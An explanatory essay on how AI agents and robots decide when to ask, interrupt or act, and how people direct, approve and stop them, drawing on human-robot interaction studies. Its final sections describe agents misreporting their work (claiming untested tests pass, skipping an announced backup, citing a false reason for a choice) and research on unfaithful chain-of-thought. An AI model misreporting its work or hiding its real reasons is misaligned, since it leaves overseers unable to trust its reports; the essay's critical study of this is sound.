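Combining questions can also save time. Suppose the agent has four separate doubts, each with a 5% chance of a 30-minute mistake. None alone justifies a 2-minute interruption, but together the mistakes would waste an average of 6 minutes. If the person spends most of the 2 minutes breaking off and resuming work, each additional question might take only half a minute. All four would then take 3.5 minutes, so the agent should ask them together.

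### An email assistant with two thresholds

This rule simplifies one that Horvitz applied to LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email (*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, 1999). When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. The developers had first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

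The analyst's agent has a job to do, so it must either ask or act. LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, and most messages probably needed none, so it could also do nothing. It used two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

To find the thresholds, Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The numbers here are only an illustration:

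| What the program does | If the user wants an appointment | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Creates the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of each choice is *p* times the first number plus (1 − *p*) times the second. At *p* = 0.5, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.7, asking 0.85 and creating the appointment 0.6, so the program should ask. The best choice changes where the expected utilities of two neighboring options are equal, so the program should do nothing when *p* is below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and create the appointment above 86%.

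An unwanted question or window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers the 0.8 to 0.6 and the 0.2 to 0, the program should not ask until the probability reaches 44%, while the threshold for acting stays at 86%. For a message with a probability of 35%, the program would ask if the user was not busy and otherwise do nothing.

LookOut also timed its offers according to the length of the message. In a study of several users, Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, although the delay levelled off for very long ones. If the user ignored LookOut's question, it withdrew the question after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. In its spoken mode, it waited longer if it detected a "hmm".

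An agent that is unsure can also do a less precise job. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Similarly, if adding the second quarter took only a minute, the analyst's agent could put both quarters in the report instead of asking.

Horvitz does not report whether LookOut saved its users any time. The method also depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that estimates its chance of error at 5% when it is really 15% will proceed without asking, losing an average of 4.5 minutes to avoid a 2-minute question. LookOut could improve its estimates by recording whether users opened the calendar after reading a message, but an agent that writes a different report each time gets less feedback of this kind.

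The wording of a question affects how much the answer reveals. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that hands people the objects they request and asks "this one?" only when a request is ambiguous. If there are two wrenches on the table and the user rejects the first, the robot can infer that they want the other, but with six wrenches a "no" would still leave five, so it would be better to ask which one.

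### Four ways to interrupt

Even a short interruption can do serious harm. In Detroit, an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew during their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible wind shear. The crew never resumed the checklist. They took off without setting the wing flaps properly, and the aircraft crashed.

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, cites this accident and then compares ways of reducing such harm. He had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each round of four and a half minutes, 80 small matching problems also arrived, about one every 3.4 seconds. Whenever a problem was on the screen, it covered the game, which kept running underneath. Everyone played with each of four methods:

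- *Immediate*: each problem appeared as soon as it arrived.
- *Negotiated*: a brief flash announced the problem, and the player decided when to open it.
- *Mediated*: a program held problems back until few diplomats were in the air, or until too many problems were waiting.
- *Scheduled*: the problems that had arrived appeared together every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
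| Catching diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Starting and finishing problems promptly | Immediate | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Leaving few problems undone | Immediate and mediated | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Giving few wrong answers | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching between tasks as little as possible | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

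People saved fewer diplomats with each of the four methods than without interruptions. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where small delays matter.

People gave the most wrong answers with immediate interruption, partly because they attempted more problems. The share of attempted problems they got wrong was significantly higher than with the schedule, but not significantly higher than with the other two methods. Players probably did so badly in the game with the schedule because about seven problems had built up by each switch, and the game stayed hidden until they had solved them all.

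More surprisingly, people did not save significantly more diplomats with the mediator, which waited for quieter moments, than with immediate interruption. The mediator's timing depended only on how many diplomats were in the air, whereas a player could also judge when the next one would need catching. McFarlane noticed that when people could choose the moment, some learned to fit a single problem between two catches, while others stayed with the game until the screen was almost empty and then worked through all the waiting problems. A mediator that predicted the next catch might have done better, but he did not test one.

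Negotiation was the first choice of 17 people, while 18 preferred one of the other methods. People tended to do better with the method they liked, so McFarlane suggests letting users choose. But participants gave their preferences after playing, so some may have liked a method because they had done well with it. Assigning some people their preferred method and others a different one would show whether having the choice improves performance.

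Few people at work are interrupted every 3.4 seconds, as participants in McFarlane's experiment were. The matching problems also had nothing to do with the game, whereas an agent's question usually concerns the person's own project. The person might find such a question easier to answer, or might need several minutes to remember the details. McFarlane notes that the results could have been different if the two tasks had depended on each other.

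### When nobody answers

With negotiation, the person may put off the question for too long or never notice it, so the machine needs a plan for what to do if no answer comes.

In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe a remotely driven robot whose sensors disagree about whether something is in its way. It could wait for the path to clear, take a detour or drive on, but each choice has a drawback. In their system, the robot can send the operator a camera image and ask.

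Suppose a detour takes 5 minutes, hitting an obstacle would delay the robot by an hour, and there is a 10% chance that the obstacle is real. Driving on would delay the robot by 6 minutes on average, so without help it should take the detour. An operator who could tell from the image whether the path was clear would spare it the detour nine times out of ten, saving an average of 4.5 minutes. If the operator's time is worth as much as the robot's, asking is worthwhile as long as answering takes less than 4.5 minutes.

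Each of the robot's questions has a priority and can have an expiry time. If the operator does not respond, the system can let the robot decide for itself, and in this example it would take the detour. The default should be an action that does little harm if it is wrong. An agent that gets no reply can reasonably start a report based on its best guess, but it should not treat silence as permission to delete the old one.

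For *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight people use a handheld computer to drive a robot that could ask them questions around a cluttered laboratory. A small blinking light announced each question, and the driver had to tap it to see the question, an approach called negotiated interruption. Some drivers put off answering for a long time, particularly during difficult manoeuvres, while others stopped what they were doing to reply.

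Some questions expired before anyone noticed them. One driver who had missed several said she would have answered at once if she had seen the light. Three others noticed questions disappearing. When the researchers reminded them that the robot logged every exchange, they checked the log immediately but rarely used it again.

The robot repeated other questions too often. It stopped to ask for a new safety limit whenever its battery voltage fell below the current one, which happened repeatedly because the voltage fluctuated as the robot turned. One driver began to ignore the blinking light because he assumed it signalled the same question again, which he compared to spam. Another grew tired of a run of different questions and stopped answering until the robot would not move.

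Repeated questions also affected the answers. When the robot asked how high to set its temperature limit, one driver chose a very high value so that it would not bother her again. Asking a question can therefore make answers to later ones worse, much as false alarms slow people's responses to true alerts. An hour lost to overheating because of a careless answer would outweigh the few seconds spent replying.

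Fong and colleagues suggest a dialogue system that takes timing and the user's preferences into account. A simpler fix would be for the robot to ask about its battery only after the voltage has stayed low for, say, ten seconds, because a sharp turn lowers it only briefly. The robot could also reuse an earlier answer unless conditions had clearly worsened.

Drivers also needed enough context to answer. The robot sent a picture with the question "Can I drive through?", but one driver still could not tell where it meant to go. Fong and colleagues suggest marking the obstacle or the intended route on the image. For the same reason, the analyst's agent should ask "January to March, or February to April?" instead of "Which quarter?", because the analyst may not realise there are two possibilities.

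*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, a paper on the same approach, proposes that the robot also take into account how well each operator can answer. The study with eight drivers gives this some support. Novices said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering, but they too found the dialogue useful for keeping track of the robot.

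The study was small and did not include a robot that never asked questions, so it cannot show whether the questions improved the driving. The researchers also triggered some of the questions artificially and kept asking the drivers to explain what they were doing. The drivers' explanations revealed a lot about how they reacted, but having to give them may have made the drivers less patient with the robot.

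### Volunteered and requested information

Partners can avoid some questions by volunteering the answers. In Blocks World for Teams, a player who has delivered the red block can say so at once or wait for a teammate to ask. Volunteering saves the teammate from writing a question and waiting for a reply, but wastes their time if they did not need to know.

In the experiment where 13 silent teams of four sent each other messages through a menu, players volunteered information about ten times as often as they asked for it or gave commands. In the tasks of medium and high difficulty, the five fastest teams volunteered information at a significantly higher rate than the five slowest and sent more messages per request. In the easy task, neither measure differed significantly.

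The first comparison favours fast teams simply because the researchers measured messages per second. A team that sends 20 messages in two minutes has a higher rate than one that sends the same 20 in three. The number of messages per request is better evidence because it does not depend on how long a team took. But fast teams may have had more to report, as with the messages about the next block. The players had also practised as a team, so they had some idea of what the others would need. A newly installed agent has no such experience unless its designers provide it.

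An agent that volunteers information must decide what to say, how much to say and when to say it, and it can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, an agent that finds an error in the sales data could report the error or the number of files it has read. It could describe the error in one line or twenty, and do so immediately or with the finished report. A complaint that an agent "talks too much" could be about any of these choices, and shortening its messages will not help if they arrive at the wrong moment.

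McFarlane's experiment is useful here because it changed the timing but kept the problems the same. By contrast, the message filters in the block game with heavy blocks changed both the content and the number of messages, so that experiment cannot show whether the same number of better-chosen messages would have helped as much.

### A cart that speaks up in an emergency

A resuscitation team has little time to ask a machine for anything. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) tested a robotic crash cart (a set of drawers with emergency supplies) that offered help unprompted. It indicated which drawer held the item the team needed and reminded them when to give medication. A researcher behind the cart controlled these messages, choosing the drawer by following the team's conversation and sending the reminders at fixed intervals.

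The 84 participants worked in groups of three or four on a patient manikin in five-minute exercises. Each group used three versions of the cart. One announced the drawer aloud and flashed its lights as a medication reminder. Another used its lights to indicate the drawer and gave the reminder aloud. The third gave no help.

Participants reported the lowest workload with the version of the cart that spoke the drawer number and used lights for reminders, and they rated it the most useful and easiest to use. The reverse arrangement came second on these measures, ahead of the version that gave no help.

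This may be because hearing "drawer 3" is easier than finding a flashing drawer, while a light can repeat a reminder without interrupting the team's conversation. But the two versions differed in how they gave both kinds of message, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Testing one version with speech for both and another with lights for both would separate the effects.

The results also come entirely from questionnaires. Tanjim and colleagues did not report whether teams found supplies sooner or gave medication on time. They analysed the answers as if all 84 people had taken part independently, although members of a group shared the same exercise. A problem in one group could have affected three or four sets of ratings, so the reported statistics make the differences look more certain than they are.

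In the pilot sessions, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people started searching the drawers before it finished. For the main study, the researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" and put numbers on the drawers. At three words a second, the shorter message saves about a second. With the polite version, listeners had to wait until the last word to learn which drawer to open.

How much information to volunteer may also depend on the task. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency*, tested a dashboard robot with 30 people in a driving simulator. The robot spoke up when a friend phoned and when the driver exceeded the speed limit. They conclude that drivers need different amounts of information in the two situations. They also cite a study in which people were more receptive to moderately proactive robots than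 to ones that offered help very often or very rarely.

A software agent's unprompted suggestion is much like LookOut's offer of an appointment. Suppose an agent repairing a login page notices a slow database query elsewhere in the program. Fixing the query without being asked would give the programmer more changes to review, and asking about it immediately would interrupt them for something that can wait. The agent could instead mention it in a line at the end of its summary, which the programmer could read in a few seconds and ignore if they wished. But if the agent noticed that the login page was exposing passwords, it should interrupt, because delay could do harm.

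### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records of real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can work for many steps before it returns to the user. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster and were more frequent than the interruptions.

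This fits the rule if complex tasks create more doubts or make mistakes more serious. It does not show that the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary. Anthropic also trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, and some product features, such as a mode for planning before starting work, may affect how often it stops.

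The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The choice between asking and guessing arises mainly in the first and third rows, which make up 48% of the stops. An agent cannot guess a missing password or the result of a test that only the user can run, although it can often work on something else while it waits. When an agent needs approval, the user's settings may already require it to ask.

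People's reasons for interrupting an agent suggest where more questions might help. In 32% of cases, they stepped in to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. A question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but only if the agent had some sign that it was missing something. An agent confidently using the wrong database has no obvious reason to ask about it. In another 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and more questions could have made the delays worse.

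New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Newer users let the agent work without approving each of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users interrupt more because they let the agent work and step in when they see a problem, while beginners check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they watched. Comparing both groups on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

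Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents may need less help, but the staff and the product also changed over those months. The company's figures for users in general come from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer agents may ask more or less often.

Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data, so a language model sorted the sessions and identified the reasons for stopping. The categories are therefore approximate. The findings also come mostly from programming, where people can often test the result. A lawyer who cannot easily check a contract might want the agent to ask more questions before it starts.

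Developers could test whether an agent's questions are worthwhile by having it record what it would have done without an answer and comparing that with what the user chooses. Suppose, as in the sales report, that a wrong choice wastes 30 minutes and a question takes 2 minutes. If users pick the agent's intended option 98 times out of 100, the questions take 200 minutes and save only 60. If users pick it 80 times, the questions save 600 minutes. During the test, the agent should list the options in random order and not reveal which one it prefers, because a busy user may accept whatever it recommends.

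## How people direct and correct the machine

An analyst can tell an AI agent which quarter a sales report should cover without waiting to be asked. The instruction can apply to that report alone or to all future ones. If the agent proposes a plan, the analyst can change a step, approve it or stop the work. To do any of this sensibly, the analyst needs information, much of which must come from the agent.

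| Message to the agent | What the analyst must know first | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Command: "Use February to April" | How far the agent has got | Status message |
| Standing rule: "Always use financial quarters" | When the rule will apply, and when it shouldn't | Explanations that mention the rule |
| Named plan: "Run the month-end report" | Which steps the name covers | List of steps |
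| Edit: "Check the totals before step 4" | What the agent intends and what it is able to do | Stated intention |
| Approval: "Go ahead" | Whether the step is right and whether it can be undone | Stated intention, with evidence |
| Stop | That something is going wrong | Alert or status message |

The right command depends on what the agent has already done. "Use February to April" is enough before the agent starts work, but if the agent has already emailed the report to the director, the analyst also needs to tell it to send a correction.

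### Commands and implicit messages between people

Before designing a robot teammate, Shah studied how people respond to each other (*Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams*, 2011). She and Cynthia Breazeal had 60 people build block structures in pairs. One partner could handle only tan blocks and the other only coloured ones, so they had to coordinate closely.

Two analysts coded 95 commands and 192 implicit messages from the recordings. A command specified at least two of the action, the block and the place. Implicit messages, such as saying "Structure 1 complete" or pointing, gave information without ordering anything.

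People responded to 99% of commands with their next action, compared with 80% of implicit messages (p = 0.003). Shah suggests that commands disrupt people's work by making them drop what they are doing, whereas implicit messages let them finish first. She did not measure this disruption.

Commands were also more likely to refer to a single possible action: about 90% did, compared with 53% of the implicit messages that included words. Someone who hears that structure 1 is complete may have nothing to do about it yet, so a later response does not necessarily mean they reacted more slowly. Pointing without speaking always referred to one action but still seemed to leave the partner free to choose when to act, though this finding is based on only 26 gestures.

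Pairs under time pressure that used a larger share of implicit messages tended to finish sooner (r = 0.78). Earlier research cited by Butchibabu and colleagues also found that teams under time pressure worked faster when they shifted to implicit coordination. But partners who understand a task well need fewer commands and also work faster, so the correlation doesn't show that giving fewer commands would help a struggling pair.

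### Ordering each step or letting the robot choose

Shah then tested a robot that worked from implicit messages. Sixteen people each built three structures, twice, with a mobile robot called Nexi, which could fetch bags of parts but not assemble them. Eight people told the robot which bag to fetch each time. For the other eight, the robot chose, using a shared plan and the person's reports of starting and finishing each part. It was also programmed to try to avoid making the person wait. Both groups gave progress reports, so the main difference was who chose the bags.

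| | Person ordered each bag | Robot chose |
|---|---|---|
| Person's idle time, first and second trials | 45 and 43 seconds | 5 and 8 seconds |
| Time to finish, first and second trials | 924 and 726 seconds | 816 and 674 seconds |

The groups differed significantly in idle time but not in finishing time. The second group finished the first trial 108 seconds sooner, and less waiting can account for only 40 of those seconds. The rest may be due to chance or to the time people spent working out what to order.

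People had to order a bag about a minute and a half before they ran out of parts, because the robot took 65 to 120 seconds to fetch one. One participant wrote, "If I asked for material out of order, it was my fault."

The robot could choose sensibly because it had the whole plan in advance, including how long each activity was likely to take. Someone who decided to build a different structure would have had to tell it. The program also could not replan partway through an activity, so the rules required both partners to finish whatever they had announced.

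The robot Nexi nodded whenever it received a spoken command, which confirmed that the command had arrived but not that Nexi had interpreted it correctly. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005), people guided a robot through a physical task with speech and gestures. Questionnaires and video recordings both suggested that non-verbal communication helped.

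### A table of who can do what

Designers need to decide which commands a system should accept and what the person must see to give them. In Johnson and colleagues' Coactive Design method, designers use a table to work this out. They break the task into steps, list what each step requires, and use colours to rate each partner's ability to perform or support it.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
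|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity it needs | Has to help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

They then repeat the ratings with a different performer to compare ways of dividing the work. For each arrangement they want to support, they ask what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct.

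The method's developers used it to prepare a simulated humanoid robot for a contest in which it had to pick up a hose. In simplified form, their reasoning about four of the steps was:

| Step | Robot | Remote operator | What the system must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily | Video for the operator, and a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
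| Keep its balance while walking | Can do it | Can hardly help, because of the network delay | A reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A preview of the arm's position, and a way to adjust it |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | A view of the hand and hose from any side |

Because of the table, the team did not write a program to recognise hoses, which would never have been as reliable as the operator. The table also helped them decide where the operator needed two methods of control. To move the hand, the operator could either drag a virtual arm into place or control individual joints. The virtual arm turned red if the real one could not reach that position. About 99% of the operator's arm commands used the virtual arm, but without joint control the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

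### The robotics contest

The US defence research agency DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each operated a simulated robot over a network with limited bandwidth and a delay of at least half a second. The three tasks were to walk over rough ground, to attach a hose and turn on a valve, and to drive a car. Each task had five runs of up to 30 minutes.

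Johnson and colleagues' team came first with 52 of 60 points, while the teams in second and third place scored 39 and 34. Their robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so the lead did not come simply from falling less.

A team using Coactive Design built a very good system in nine months, but this result doesn't show how much the method contributed. Only one team is known to have used it, and teams also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. A fairer test would give comparable teams the same robot and teach the method to a random half of them.

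### Plans that a person can call on

The records of how the operator used scripts are more informative than the score. A script is a recorded sequence of actions that the robot can repeat, so the operator can start one instead of giving many separate commands.

The first scripts for grasping the hose ran from start to finish. They often failed because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to do so. The team then made the scripts run one step at a time, with a preview of the next action. The operator could now spot a mistake but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also correct, repeat or skip a step.

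During the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check the result and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed even with this help, but the team recovered every time. Some of the pauses were probably unnecessary, but nobody can know which scripts would have succeeded without them.

A plan for several partners needs to show the different ways they could reach a goal and the information each activity needs and produces. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) builds on Coactive Design with "joint activity graphs", which describe both. Drones and ground vehicles used these graphs to adapt to changes in a game of capture the flag. According to the paper, teammates need to know who is doing which task, what they have started and finished, and what the results were. An analyst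 who asks several agents to "run the month-end report" would need the same information to step in when one of them fails.

### Learning priorities from yes and no

Sometimes a person wants to change what the machine is trying to achieve rather than correct a particular action. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested whether robots could learn what a person wants them to achieve from simple approvals and refusals. In their game, three robot scouts cross an unknown map. Their possible goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources, and only the person knows how much each one matters.

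In each round, every robot proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects it. The robots then update their estimate of the person's priorities. They assume that accepted routes fit those priorities better than rejected ones, and that a helpful person chooses the answers that will teach the robots the most.

A simplified example shows why explanations might help the robots learn. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to the person caring most about speed and 50% to their caring most about gold, and it proposes a short route that misses some gold. If an explanation makes this trade-off clear, the person might accept the route 90% of the time if they care most about speed and 20% if they care most about gold. An acceptance then raises the probability that they care most about speed to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the person sees only a line on a map, they might accept the route 60%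 of the time if they care most about speed and 50% if they care most about gold, so an acceptance raises the probability only to 55%.

The researchers divided 135 people into three equal groups. They compared the robots' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| What the robots gave with each proposal | Correlation with the person's true priorities |
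|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.2 |
| One sentence on the route's main benefit | 0.4 |
| Benefits, costs and changes in the robots' estimates | 0.5 |

If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.5 means that the robots put 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and a correlation of 0.2 means that they put 60% in the right order. The robots reached their final accuracy about a quarter of the way through the game.

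The robots learned about equally well with brief and full explanations (the difference was not significant), but full explanations helped people work out what the robots had inferred. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this understanding could not improve the feedback much because people could only accept or reject three proposals. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers left the effect on task performance to future work.

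The experiment also leaves open whether robots should learn priorities from feedback. Yuan and colleagues argue that people's needs are often too varied to program in advance, but participants in this game saw the exact importance of each goal as a percentage and could have entered it directly. They used sliders during the game to estimate the robots' priorities, though the robots never received those answers. Letting one group set the priorities with sliders would show when learning from feedback is worth the extra effort.

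### Stating back the person's goal

When a machine shows what it has inferred, the person can correct it. In the tool-fetching game described earlier, Amitai and colleagues had a software partner display the stations it had not ruled out as destinations, but the display did not reduce the number of steps people needed.

The paper's title says that sharing such guesses improves how people perceive the collaboration, but the evidence is weak. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The claim relies on written comments, in which 36% of people without the display expressed confusion about the partner's behaviour. But 45% of those who could call up the display when they wanted it still described the partner as inefficient or unresponsive.

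These results do not contradict Yuan's, because Yuan and colleagues measured how accurately the robots learned, while Amitai and colleagues measured how well the team performed. The display in the tool-fetching game also added little to what people could already see, whereas people can tell little from a robot's route alone about how it weighs four competing goals.

In both games, people had no way to correct a wrong guess in words. An AI agent can write "I'm assuming this report is for the director", and the analyst can reply "No, for the sales team".

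### Corrections that should last

A person who corrects a machine often wants the correction to apply next time too. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* proposes that household robots built on language models learn preferences from direct instructions and other feedback, and apply them to later tasks.

To use a correction later, the machine must retain it and recognise when it applies. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how well people and a language model build shared understanding over several tasks. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One partner saw a pattern of four pieces and described it, and the other had to recreate it from 24 similar pieces. In half of the teams, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress.

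Teams with a shared view of the board solved significantly more puzzles (p < 0.001). In earlier studies, human teams asked and checked more to make up for not having a shared view, but the human-AI teams without one did so less. When one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe the board.

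The teams also did not become more accurate over the four puzzles, although the same pieces kept reappearing. Poelitz and colleagues found that the model often failed to retain corrections. For example, a person told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. This example is ambiguous, because the pattern had changed and the model had no information that the piece needed the same rotation again. An instruction to rotate a piece applies only once unless the person says it also covers later puzzles.

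People adapted to the model more than the model adapted to them. It referred to pieces by code numbers, and some people began to do the same, with messages such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This made their instructions precise, but they had to remember the codes or look them up.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and the researchers caution that other models may behave differently. Newer models may well retain corrections better, but an agent that remembers a rule may apply it where the person no longer wants it. For example, "Always use financial quarters" would be wrong in a report for a partner company whose year starts in January. If the agent notes "Using financial quarters, as you asked in May", the analyst can make an exception.

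### Editing a plan before it runs

Many language-model agents can write a plan before they act, which lets people correct several steps at once. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In a simulation, the agent handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking a flight.

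Some people could edit the plan, some could check each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Those who checked actions could approve each one, give feedback or choose a different action themselves.

Editing well required some knowledge of how the agent worked. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so if one step contained two currency trades, it might carry out only one. A person had to notice this and split the step. The interface listed the available actions and the details each one needed.

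In a study by He and colleagues, involving people could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But in some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse. Being involved was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions.

It did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. The researchers counted a judgment as right when a person trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a wrong one. They suggest that people accepted some wrong plans because the plans looked plausible. A written plan can hide an omission, as the vehicle-planning program's calculations did.

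The choice of tasks makes it hard to say when people should be involved. People considered all three tasks with flawed plans risky and all three with correct plans safe. They may have edited the plans for the risky tasks more carefully because of the stakes, or found more to improve because those plans were worse. Giving people both a good and a bad plan for the same task would separate these explanations.

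Editing plans may also become less useful as agents improve. Suppose people repair half of the flawed plans they see but spoil one in ten of the good ones. If 50 of 100 plans are flawed, editing repairs 25 and spoils 5. If only 10 are flawed, it repairs 5 and spoils 9. Below about 17 flawed plans in 100, editing spoils more plans than it repairs. A designer could reduce the harm by having the agent point out what an edit would change before accepting it, such as "This removes the check on the account balance".

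### Approving and stopping

Approving every action takes time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent's job has 12 steps, two of which it cannot undo, and each approval takes 15 seconds. Approving the ten reversible steps takes 2.5 minutes. If each of them has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake takes 2 minutes to undo, skipping those approvals loses only 1 minute on average. But if a mistake in either irreversible step would set the work back an hour, a 5% chance of one means an average loss of 3 minutes, so a 15-second check is worthwhile.

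This calculation assumes that people catch every mistake when they check. If they click "Proceed" out of habit, approvals take time but prevent few mistakes. A request for approval should therefore include details the person can verify quickly, such as the account name and payment amount. He and colleagues did not compare different numbers of approval requests, so their experiment cannot show whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer.

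A person can stop a machine without knowing how to fix the problem, but the stop has to arrive in time. In the robotics contest, the operator could hardly help the robot keep its balance because of the half-second delay. Pausing a script before its next action was much more practical, because the operator could preview the action first.

Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. Suppose an analyst stops an agent after it has moved 250 of 400 customer records to a new database. If the agent replies only "Stopped", the analyst has to search both databases to find out where the records are. If it replies "Stopped after moving 250 records. The other 150 are still in the old database", the analyst can decide whether to resume the transfer or reverse it.

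## When messages do not match what the machine does

Status messages, announcements and explanations help a partner only if they are true. If an agent reports that it stopped "after moving 250 records", the analyst will plan around that number. But the agent may have moved only 230 before it lost the connection, or it may have taken the figure from its plan without checking the database.

A conventional status display is usually driven by the state of the system. In a simple fuel gauge, a float in the tank moves a contact, which changes the current that moves the needle. Such a display can still be wrong. For example, a lamp may light when a controller orders a valve to close, whether or not the valve moves. But an engineer can trace the wiring to find out what the lamp indicates, and a single correction fixes every later message.

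A language model writes a status report by choosing words that are likely to follow from the instructions, commands and results it has received. The report is often right because the results are part of that input, but nothing in this process ensures that a number in the report matches the number in the database. At the end of a job to move 400 records, a model can write "All 400 records moved successfully" without having counted anything, because that is a normal way to end such a job.

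### Three kinds of false message

| Failure | What the agent writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong report | "All 40 tests pass" | It ran only 12 of the tests |
| Announced action not carried out | "I'll back up the database, then delete the old records" | It deleted the records without a backup |
| Plausible reason that was not the real one | "I chose supplier B because it delivers sooner" | It chose B because the manager had praised B earlier |

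A person can discover the wrong report by checking the record of commands and results. The record also shows the missing backup, though perhaps too late to save the data. The false reason is harder to discover, because the record shows that the agent chose supplier B but not why. Checking the delivery times may not help either, because supplier B could deliver sooner even if that was not why the agent chose it.

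All of these failures can happen without any intention to deceive. The software cook in one of the Overcooked experiments often announced one subtask and then did another, although nobody had designed it to mislead its partner. A true message can also mislead, as "Sales data loaded" did when the agent had used last week's export.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior to judge faithfulness.

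In a common test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 9 of those cases. Its faithfulness score is 9 / 30, or 30%. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so if 5 of the switches would have happened without the hint, a fairer score is 9 / 25, or 36%.

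*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models picked answers because of superficial cues in the prompt, then wrote reasoning that justified those answers on other grounds. In other early experiments, Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended much on the written reasoning.

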